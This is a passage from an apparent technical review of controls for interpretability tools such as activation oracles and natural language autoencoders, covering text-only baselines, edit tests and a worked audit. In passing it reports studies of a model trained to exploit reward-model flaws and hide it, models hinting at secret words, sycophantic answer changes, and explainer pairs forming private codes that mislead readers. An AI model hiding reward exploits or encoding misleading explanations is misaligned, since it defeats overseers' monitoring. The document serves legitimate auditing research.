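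Jakkli and colleagues therefore compared activations from the same words in different contexts. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with key information missing. One version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its floor area. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning. They inserted each fragment from a complete problem into the model's reasoning about the incomplete one.

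The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the fragments in their original context, where nothing was missing, and for 57% in the incomplete problems. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it identified the missing information at most once. This is strong evidence that the oracle wasn't detecting the model's confusion, but weaker evidence about why, because such bland fragments may contain no sign of the confusion.

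A probe on the same activations can help settle that question. In another experiment, Qwen changed its answer to match a user's stated opinion and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60, while a probe reached 0.77. The activations therefore seem to have contained the relevant information, although Jakkli and colleagues tested the probe on its own training data, so its score on new data would probably be lower.

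They also edited the model's reasoning to introduce a different mistake while keeping the probed words the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. When the reasoning was edited to check the last digit instead, the oracle mentioned the last digit. Its answer depended on the activation, but someone reading the previous sentence could have given the same answer.

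*AObench*, a set of tests for activation oracles, includes a similar comparison. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues designed it to resist text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They also trained better oracles, partly on questions about what a model will write next, which another language model wrote to be hard to answer from the text so far. The average score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 with the original training recipe to 0.435 with the full new one, and the new oracles were noticeably more sensitive to context when the words stayed the same.

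These gains don't rule out text inversion. Some *AObench* tasks check whether the oracle gets the topic right or avoids inventing details, and better text recovery would help with both. The test with identical words stops the oracle from relying on the words at the probed positions, but activations also carry information about earlier text, so an oracle could still pass by recovering that.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor results on sycophancy largely to calibration. On their version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 despite an AUROC of 0.83, because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. But calibration can't explain the earlier score of 0.60, because that was also an AUROC. The two experiments differed in other ways, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

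### What a reader of the text can do

A text-only baseline removes the activation but is not a null input. The text contains all the input-specific information the model had when it computed the activation, often more than a single activation retains. If an explainer does no better than a null input, there is no evidence that it reads the activation. But an explainer could read the activation accurately and still only match the text-only baseline, if the activation held nothing that wasn't already clear from the text.

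Li and colleagues used this baseline on a task from earlier work on explainers. The model under study reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the explainer has to name the currency. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into the prompt of a copy of the model without further training, and latent interpretation tuning, which trains the copy to answer questions about all the activations from one layer. For the text-only baseline, they gave the original model the text and the question.

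Patchscopes averaged 0.38 on Llama 3 and 0.27 on Ministral. Latent interpretation tuning averaged 0.64 on Llama 3 and 0.61 on Ministral, while the same models reading only the text averaged 0.64 and 0.68. About three quarters of text-only Ministral's lead over latent interpretation tuning came from one category, matching stars to constellations.

Text inversion can explain the explainers' success only if the activations contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which answered without seeing any activations.

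| Question (Llama 3) | Latent interpretation tuning | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The reconstructed text was practically as good as the original in every category, so text inversion could account for nearly all of the explainer's score. The experiment doesn't show that the explainer works this way, and the explainer's scores follow a slightly different pattern. The explainer leads on athletes, perhaps because it was trained to answer briefly and the scoring counts an answer only if it appears within the first 20 tokens.

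Reconstruction is harder from a single activation. Llama 3 averaged about 0.31 with the best reconstructions. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 when it inserted the activation at every layer in turn and was counted as correct if any of the resulting answers was right, but only 0.10 with one insertion and one answer.

Deliberate text inversion can outperform explainers that answer directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) trained a model to reconstruct up to 64 tokens from the last activation, and a separate model then answered questions from the reconstruction alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, this scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for latent interpretation tuning and 0.423 for an activation oracle. Some of the lead may come from a training stage that rewarded reconstructions using the same judge model that later graded the answers. Before that stage, the method scored 0.458. The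 questions all concern the input text, so a high score shows that the text is recoverable but is little evidence of how the model interpreted it.

Bauer and colleagues compared their oracles with a model trained on the same objective but given all the preceding text instead of activations. The text-only model did about as well. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They point out that an oracle that only matched such a model could still help a researcher find out whether a particular activation contains some piece of information.

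*CHIVE* (Karvonen et al.) uses a text-only reader as the baseline for every score. It finds surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named max and min, but in only 1 of 30 after they were renamed a and b. A predictor model reads the original conversation and estimates whether a proposed edit will change the behaviour. It may also consult an interpretability tool up to five times. Text inversion can't improve the score because the predictor already has the text.

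The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did change the predictions. For example, access to the NLA changed Claude's verdict on 16% of the edits that had an effect and 10% of those that didn't, mostly towards "no effect". This raised its accuracy on edits without an effect from 74% to 81% but lowered it on edits with an effect from 73% to 63%.

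The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Sometimes they were misleading. In one conversation, the user hadn't mentioned the Twitch channel "xqc", but Gemma looked it up because it was the default value in the description of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations referred to famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

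*CHIVE* covers mostly simple behaviour whose cause is visible in the prompt, which favours a text-only baseline. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, to investigate more complex behaviour. Most of these investigations lack a text-only comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

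### Two models that know different things

An activation from a different model is the most demanding replacement, because the text stays the same and only the model that read it changes. But if the models are unrelated, a failure is hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral explainer on Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 in the six categories, although Ministral scored at least 0.45 in each when given the text. The explainer apparently couldn't recover even the text from the activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that explainers generally do better when their own activations resemble those of the model under study.

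Better training removes most of this difficulty. With the adapter from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a small Qwen model explained Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did (average similarity to the correct answers was 0.369, compared with 0.379 for Llama). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model's reconstructions of Llama's input text were slightly more useful than Llama's own. Using a different model's activation is therefore a fair test only if the explainer can read it.

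Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning a copy of Llama on facts about imaginary people, such as their country and favourite food, and then giving it prompts about those people. The explainers had never seen these facts, so they could only find them in the activations or guess. In one version of the data, the facts suited the names, so a person's country was easy to guess. Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people in a second version and used invented names and facts in a third. The table gives the average accuracy over six facts.

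| Facts | Latent interpretation tuning | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit the names | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explainers did well only on questions where a guess was likely to be right. When given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, they produced answers that matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. Their answers were based on associations with the names rather than on what the model had learned. The 0.12 for Patchscopes comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

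Li and colleagues then trained the explainer on invented facts as well. Latent interpretation tuning averaged 0.24 when the model under study had also learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not. Each fact had at most ten possible values, so guessing could account for some of these scores. But a faithful explainer should have scored much lower when the model had not learned the facts.

Activation oracles have since done better on similar tests. Anthropic's paper recreated the experiment with shuffled facts about 100 people. The oracles had trained only on the original models but answered about 14% of the questions correctly on open models, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles. Many facts applied to only three to five people, so always giving the same answer would also score around 5%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, though the choice of training data made no clear difference.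 These scores may understate the oracles' ability, because the fine-tuned models hadn't learned the facts firmly. They answered over 80% of open questions about the facts correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

The same paper tested 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Each model had a different word, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would score about 5%. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% on this task from single activations. The word is not in the input, so text inversion can't explain these results.

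*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, and applied an NLA trained only on the original model. The NLA's explanations gave three different answers. Since the text and the NLA were the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations.

Explainers can therefore read some information that the text doesn't contain, but it is less certain that they can do so in ordinary models, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave conspicuous traces in activations. Jakkli and colleagues saw something similar when they added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations. The oracle mentioned the mysteries of the sea, while a language model that read the output detected nothing unusual. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do well on secret words but add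 nothing on *CHIVE* because a secret word has no connection to the prompt and so stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so an explainer can mention it without revealing that it was the cause.

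## Find which words of an explanation carry the reconstruction score

An NLA's reconstructor takes only the explanation as input, so a researcher can edit the text, rerun the reconstructor and measure how far the score falls. If deleting a sentence leaves the score unchanged, the score did not depend on that sentence. The score may depend on only a few words, even though people read the whole explanation.

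### How an NLA learns to write explanations

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm start on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

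Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the model is doing. The prompt requires the last feature to describe the very end of the text. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", the last feature Claude lists is that the name of the dynasty needs completing.

Reinforcement learning then takes over, and no more summaries are needed. Each step works as follows:

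1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector. The smaller the squared error, the higher the explanation's reward.
3. The verbalizer shifts towards the explanations that did better than others for the same activation.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring its vectors closer to the activations.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. FVE rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs. In an outside check of the public NLAs, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* measured an FVE of 0.71 on held-out data, in the middle of the reported range of 0.6 to 0.8.

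In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE rose. A reconstructor can evidently use text that no person could read, so a high FVE alone does not guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean.

### Replace the whole explanation

With an empty explanation, the reconstructor receives only its fixed prompt and outputs the same vector every time. The FVE of a constant output is at most 0, and this one could be far below 0 because the reconstructor was never trained on empty explanations. There seems to be no published empty-explanation score for the released NLAs.

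Giving the reconstructor another input's explanation is a shuffled baseline. Dingeto tried this with the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B on 598 passages, subtracting the mean before computing cosines. Mismatched pairs had an average cosine of −0.001, so the normalised score of 0.84 for matched pairs is nearly the same as their centred cosine.

An explanation that conveyed only the topic or the current token would also pass this test, so the next step is to change parts of the explanation.

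### Reword, shuffle and mask

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. They take this as evidence against hidden codes in the wording or layout.

Condensing the explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as did removing claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops, since both rewrites remove information. The second drop also suggests that contradictory claims can help the reconstructor. NLA explanations often list several ways the text might continue, and incompatible guesses together may narrow down the activation better than any one of them.

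Dingeto's edits to the Qwen explanations were more destructive. The last column of the table is the squared score, which is roughly the share of variance explained if the vectors have similar lengths.

| What the reconstructor receives | Normalised score | Square |
|---|---|---|
| The original explanation | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| A paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The explanation with synonyms | 0.70 | 0.49 |
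| The explanation with function words masked | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| The explanation with its words shuffled | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The explanation with content words masked | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The input text itself | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the gist of the explanation, not its exact wording. The paraphrase result supports this, although paraphrasing lowers the variance explained by a fifth on the squared scale. Masking the content words reduces the score to almost nothing, and this is the closest published result to scoring an empty explanation.

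Shuffling is harder to interpret because it removes most of the score while keeping all the content words. It may remove information about which of the quoted words came last in the text. The reconstructor may also do poorly because it was never trained on shuffled text.

The input text in the last row contains everything the model had read, but it scores only 0.27 because the reconstructor was trained on explanations. If the score falls after an edit, the cause may therefore be lost information, an unfamiliar format or both. A score that stays high is easier to interpret, because it shows that the reconstructor didn't need the missing words.

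### The last paragraph and the last token

One analysis of the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B covered 40,000 activations, half from ordinary documents and half from chats. Almost all the explanations the analyst read had three paragraphs. The first described the kind of document, the second quoted and explained the surrounding text, and the third named the current token and what might follow it. Removing the third paragraph raised the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together.

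This is probably because the current token predicts so much of the activation, as the group-mean baseline suggests. Consistent with this, whole-word tokens were easy to reconstruct, while spaces and punctuation marks, which occur in many different contexts, were hard.

The analyst also tried replacing paragraphs with a constant filler, a paragraph from a randomly chosen explanation. This was consistently worse than deleting them. The filler keeps the explanation's usual format but describes a different text and may name the wrong token, so, like a resample ablation, it adds false information as well as removing true information. Deletion is the better test of what a paragraph contributes, though it leaves the explanation unusually short.

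This pattern may not hold everywhere. *NLA Thought Anchors* found that, for the Qwen NLA on grade-school mathematics problems, the first sentence usually had the largest effect on both the reconstruction error and whether the explanation contained the final answer. The method generated 40 alternatives for each sentence. If the verbalizer also rewrote everything after the changed sentence, as is usual with this method, the first sentence would look more important than it is. The activations also came from around the final answer, where the current token is often a digit or a marker and may carry little information about the problem.

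The same work deleted the final answer from the explanations. At the marker just before the answer, this hurt the reconstruction more when Qwen had answered correctly than when it had made a mistake. At the answer itself, the effect was about the same in both cases. A word's contribution to the reconstruction can therefore change within a couple of tokens.

A side experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested the last paragraph by training an NLA as usual, but with only that paragraph of each warm-start summary. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after fewer training steps, compared with 0.70 for one trained on full summaries. The 0.03 gap may understate the topic's contribution, because reinforcement learning can move information about the topic into the remaining paragraph. But an explanation centred on the last few words is evidently enough for a nearly normal score.

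### Train on false summaries

The main experiment in the same work tested whether the warm-start summaries need to be true. The researchers had Claude write summaries that were related to the text but false, then trained one NLA on these and another on normal summaries. For 1,000 new texts, Claude judged which claims in each NLA's explanations were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
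|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that learned from false summaries reached almost the same FVE as the normal NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction without making the explanations true. It also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

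The false summaries were partly correct. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile pictures and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude's summary wrongly traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of materials, but it quoted "wheat" correctly. Claude quoted the last token correctly in almost every false summary. That token could account for much of the score, especially given the result for last paragraphs alone.

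The fiction may also have helped the reconstruction. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and royal scandals for texts about history, the reconstructor can learn which topic each kind of invention goes with. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the last token. Replacing the last paragraph with a correct one from a different text that ends in the same token would help separate them, because any FVE that remained could not come from this text's topic or details.

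Reinforcement learning removed words that didn't help reconstruction. When every warm-start summary ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 steps. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence that is the same in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up some of the limited tokens, but a false claim that changes with the input can be useful, so there is no such pressure to remove it.

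FVE also poorly predicts how truthful different NLAs are. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA in this experiment. Yet 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

### Flip one claim at a time

Deleting a paragraph shows whether it matters but not which of its claims do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the Opus 4.6 explanations. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy, so the change in error is at best a weak sign of whether a particular claim is true.

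The result for related falsehoods makes sense if the reconstructor uses them as hints about the topic. For example, one explanation named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. The text was about Korean historical records, so the wrong title still indicated the right topic.

Dingeto used a language model to pick out specific claims in the Qwen explanations, then replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, such as a different name. A claim counted as grounded if replacing it lowered the normalised score by more than a threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10, so the conclusion depends little on the threshold.

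The quality of the edits matters much more. With the first editing model Dingeto tried, 68% of edits changed only the intended claim. Most of the others also rewrote nearby text, which made the explanations look about seven times as grounded as they were. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99% of the time.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test often misses grounded claims. When the claim was a topic that the activation was known to encode, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. Repetition could also hide some grounded claims. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyme experiment, the explanation mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, and they changed every mention to make the steering vector. Changing only one mention might barely have affected the reconstruction. A test that changes all mentions of a fact together would be more sensitive.

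Even so, an insensitive test alone probably doesn't explain why the score is 0.84 when only a few per cent of claims are grounded. Linear probes on the same activations recovered about 6% of specific facts and 18% of the gist, after correction for chance. Much of the detail may be missing from the activation, or present only in a form that a linear probe can't read. The verbalizer still writes specific names and phrases, but the reconstructor can score nearly as well without using them.

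This makes it easy to put a false word in an explanation without lowering the score much. On the small model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one. A randomly chosen false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the least damaging one lowered it by only 0.022. Anyone using the score to check individual claims would probably miss such an edit.

### Private codes

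A reconstructor can also depend heavily on a false claim. To study this, Dingeto trained small transformers on stories built from a template, with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activations came from a point after the object but before the activity, so the true content of each activation was known exactly.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at the market with a mirror but scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while changing the correct name had almost no effect. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use these false words as signals. Dingeto calls this a private code and found such codes in all five standard training runs.

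A second reconstructor, trained without any of the first pair's explanations, provides evidence that the codes are private to that pair. With this reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims mattered as much as before, so the drop can't be explained by the second reconstructor being worse overall.

Paraphrasing wouldn't necessarily expose a code like this. If "market" stands for a forest, so does "bazaar" or the French "marché", provided the reconstructor maps them to the same concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against a consistent substitution of one meaning for another.

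Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "north" and "south" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else. The reconstructions and their scores stay the same, but a person who reads the explanations gets the directions wrong. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out.

It is less clear whether the released NLAs have such codes. Denamganaï compared each NLA's own reconstructor with one from a different NLA family. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was just as good at using the explanations to identify true accounts of a conversation. For Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests some private convention. Neither NLA has been found to have codes on the scale of those in Dingeto's toy stories.

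Codes can't explain the main weakness that Denamganaï found. Given an explanation, monitors could often pick out the conversation it described. For Qwen, they covered 58% to 74% of the distance between the shuffled baseline and a perfect score. But when a language model had to use the explanation to tell a true account of one conversation from versions with one or two false details, it covered only 12% of that distance for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model covered 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

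Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this from reconstruction, because an explanation only has to identify an activation, not describe it correctly. The results for Qwen and Gemma fit this argument well. An explanation can be good enough to find the right conversation in a collection without helping to determine who did what in it.

### Evidence that explanations became more informative

Training on reconstruction adds useful information to explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested what a language model could infer from the explanations on five tasks, using NLAs for three Claude models. Results improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. They point out that a model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that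 NLAs are needed.

A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any of the training data, which they hadn't reliably managed with other tools. The NLA's training texts didn't mention these flaws, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer itself may have supplied some of the knowledge.

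The secret-word test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids this problem because the verbalizers came from the original models. Explanations named the right secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar in ordinary text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of 4 to 8 activations than when it read the text. Its activations seem to contain information that it doesn't use when asked directly. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so at least one other model can get the information from the text.

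Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps and found that these gains did not continue throughout. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, explanations became better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for a mathematics problem. The reconstruction reward rose throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information of little use for reconstruction with information that helps more.

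Lek and colleagues provide the best evidence that the extra information is specific to the input. In their test with pairs of closely related texts, the gain from a text's own explanation and the penalty from the other text's explanation both grew during training. A judge given no explanation performed at chance.

| Change in log-probability of the correct answer | After the warm start | Later in training |
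|---|---|---|
| Gain from the right explanation | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Penalty from the twin's explanation | 0.44 to 0.83 | 0.91 to 1.86 |

Chance is a probability of 0.5, so a gain of 0.31 to 0.49 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.68 to 0.82 for the correct answer. After the warm start, this probability was 0.60 to 0.67. The improvement is real but smaller than the combined figures suggest.

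The penalty is larger than the gain partly because the score is logarithmic. If the right explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the twin's lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, the gain is 0.47 and the penalty is 0.92, although the two explanations are equally informative. The gain can never exceed 0.69, while the penalty has no limit. A large penalty therefore doesn't mean the explanations are mostly misleading.

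Lek and colleagues had a judge split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. In their three reruns of NLA training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose along with FVE, as did the number of writing defects. In the four released NLAs, that share of claims was between 76% and 93%. Yet a reader of the same explanations could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

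Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, so the increase isn't universal. The studies used different models and judges. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of false claims and writing defects, but two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other. In these studies, better reconstruction did not lower the rate of false claims.

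### What squared error can reward

Part of the reason lies in the reward itself. Many activations h could lead to the same explanation. If μ is their mean and u is the reconstructor's output, with h and u both of length 1, the average squared error for that explanation is

2 − 2 μ·u

This is smallest when u points in the direction of μ, which gives Lek and colleagues' minimum of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The minimum depends only on the mean of the activations, so a more precise explanation that rules out some possible activations without changing the mean gets the same reward. This is why "horizontal" earns no extra reward in their example of activations that point up, down, left or right.

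Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation:

noisy copy = a h + b ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the reconstructor has to hedge between the two. "Horizontal" rules out up, so it now improves the reconstruction.

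With almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation from the noisy copy without the explanation, and with nothing but noise, it is back to predicting the mean. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. In the example, "horizontal" scores about 0.69 higher than an uninformative explanation, which is log 2, the value of ruling out half the possibilities.

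The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' reruns of ordinary NLA training. Classification accuracy is the average over 12 tasks in which a judge reads only the explanation.

| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
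| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful on these tasks as ordinary NLA explanations and had fewer false claims, although most of Flow-NLA's claims still lacked support. So at least some of the false claims in ordinary NLA explanations don't help the reader.

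However, the proof doesn't explain this improvement. It shows that squared error can fail to reward a true and informative statement, not that it encourages false ones. Exact ties like the one in the example are also probably rare among real activations, because most informative statements will move the mean at least a little. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward false wording that helps the reconstructor, and caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the results.

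As a more direct remedy, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could verify from the text and a penalty for claims it could refute. When they did this for only the last 50 steps of training, the explanations became much more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts added to the activations. When they did it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid false claims by writing vague, heavily hedged explanations.

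## Choose, run and report the controls for one study

No study needs every control described so far. A control is useful if it could show that a particular claim is wrong, so the work starts with the claim:

1. Write down the claim, including the dataset, the layer and the score.
2. Name the cheapest rival explanation, meaning the least informed predictor that might score as well.
3. Choose the control that tests this rival.
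4. Give the control the same data, training budget and tuning as the tool.
5. Run both from several random seeds.
6. Report the score, the control's score and the difference together, with an interval for each.

To see how fine-tuning changes a network, researchers often refit an SAE at every checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE, and track how its features move. The extra training also moves features, even if the network stays the same, and this effect is easy to overlook. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures it by retraining the first SAE on the original network with the same recipe, so that any movement comes from the retraining alone.

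Fixing the rules before seeing the results also helps. For its final tests, *PhysSAE* wrote the predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code, and stored a time-stamped fingerprint of that code before training the networks. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, chose the layer for an intervention by how well a variable could be decoded there. Choosing the layer where the intervention worked best would have favoured the tool over its control.

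### Give the control the same chances

If the tool's score comes from a search, the control needs the same search. *PhysSAE* compares SAEs from different seeds by pairing their features to maximize total cosine similarity. It then pairs the vectors of two random dictionaries of the same size in the same way, so chance matches raise both scores.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.724 between matched features from different seeds, compared with 0.034 for a random control. The control has the same number of candidates for each feature as the real comparison, but they are drawn at random rather than picked for their similarity. Some of the gap therefore comes from the selection. The best match among 1,280 random vectors, the size of the dictionary, would probably have a cosine well above 0.034.

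Training budgets are harder to match than they look, because a flat loss curve doesn't mean that every score has settled. Liu found that agreement between dictionaries can keep rising long after the reconstruction loss has levelled off. The researcher should train the tool and the control for the same length of time, and check whether the control's reported score is still rising at the end.

The tool and the control should get the same number of tuning attempts. If a researcher tries 30 settings for the tool and one for the control, part of the difference in their scores comes from the extra attempts. The researcher should pick the best setting for each using data that isn't used to compute the final score.

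### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A team claims that its SAE captures a token's context, and tests it on 500 held-out documents. The simplest alternative is a lookup table with one entry per token, so the main control is the current-token mean.

| Measurement | FVE | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, matched pairs | 0.75 | The reconstructions account for three quarters of the variance on these documents |
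| Constant | 0 | The SAE does better than a tool that ignores the input |
| Current-token mean | 0.45 | At least 0.30 of the SAE's score comes from differences between activations that share a token |
| SAE, shuffled pairs | −0.60 | The reconstructions fit their own activations much better than they fit others |

The adjusted score is

(0.75 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.55

so the SAE explains 55% of the variance that the token leaves unexplained. This is a lower bound. The SAE's total error is 0.25 of the variance, and the variance among activations that share a token is 0.55. Even if the whole error fell there, it would be 45% of that variance. If the SAE also makes some errors about the tokens themselves, it must do better than 55% within tokens.

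The original claim still holds, since a lookup table can't explain any of this variance. But "context" could mean little more than the document's topic. If the team wants to claim that the SAE captures a sentence's meaning, the simplest alternative to rule out is a predictor that uses only the token and the topic. That requires a new control, such as shuffling among activations that share both.

The shuffle gap is 0.75 − (−0.60) = 1.35. Half of it, 0.675, is the covariance between activation and reconstruction as a share of the variance. The gap is good evidence that the SAE responds to the input, but little evidence of which information the SAE uses. A tool that output only the token mean would also have a clear gap, with a half-gap of 0.45.

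The shuffled score can also show whether reconstructions vary too little or too much. An ideal reconstructor with an FVE of 0.75 would have a shuffled FVE of −0.75, so at −0.60 the SAE's reconstructions vary too little. If they have no fixed bias, the best correction is to multiply their deviations from the mean by 0.675/0.60, or 1.125. This would raise the FVE by only about 0.01, to 0.76.

None of the four measurements tests whether the features are meaningful, or whether the network learned to represent context during training. Answering the second question requires networks with random weights.

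### Test the score against null runs

A single random network may score unusually high or low, so the researcher runs the whole procedure on several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out the test. With B null runs,

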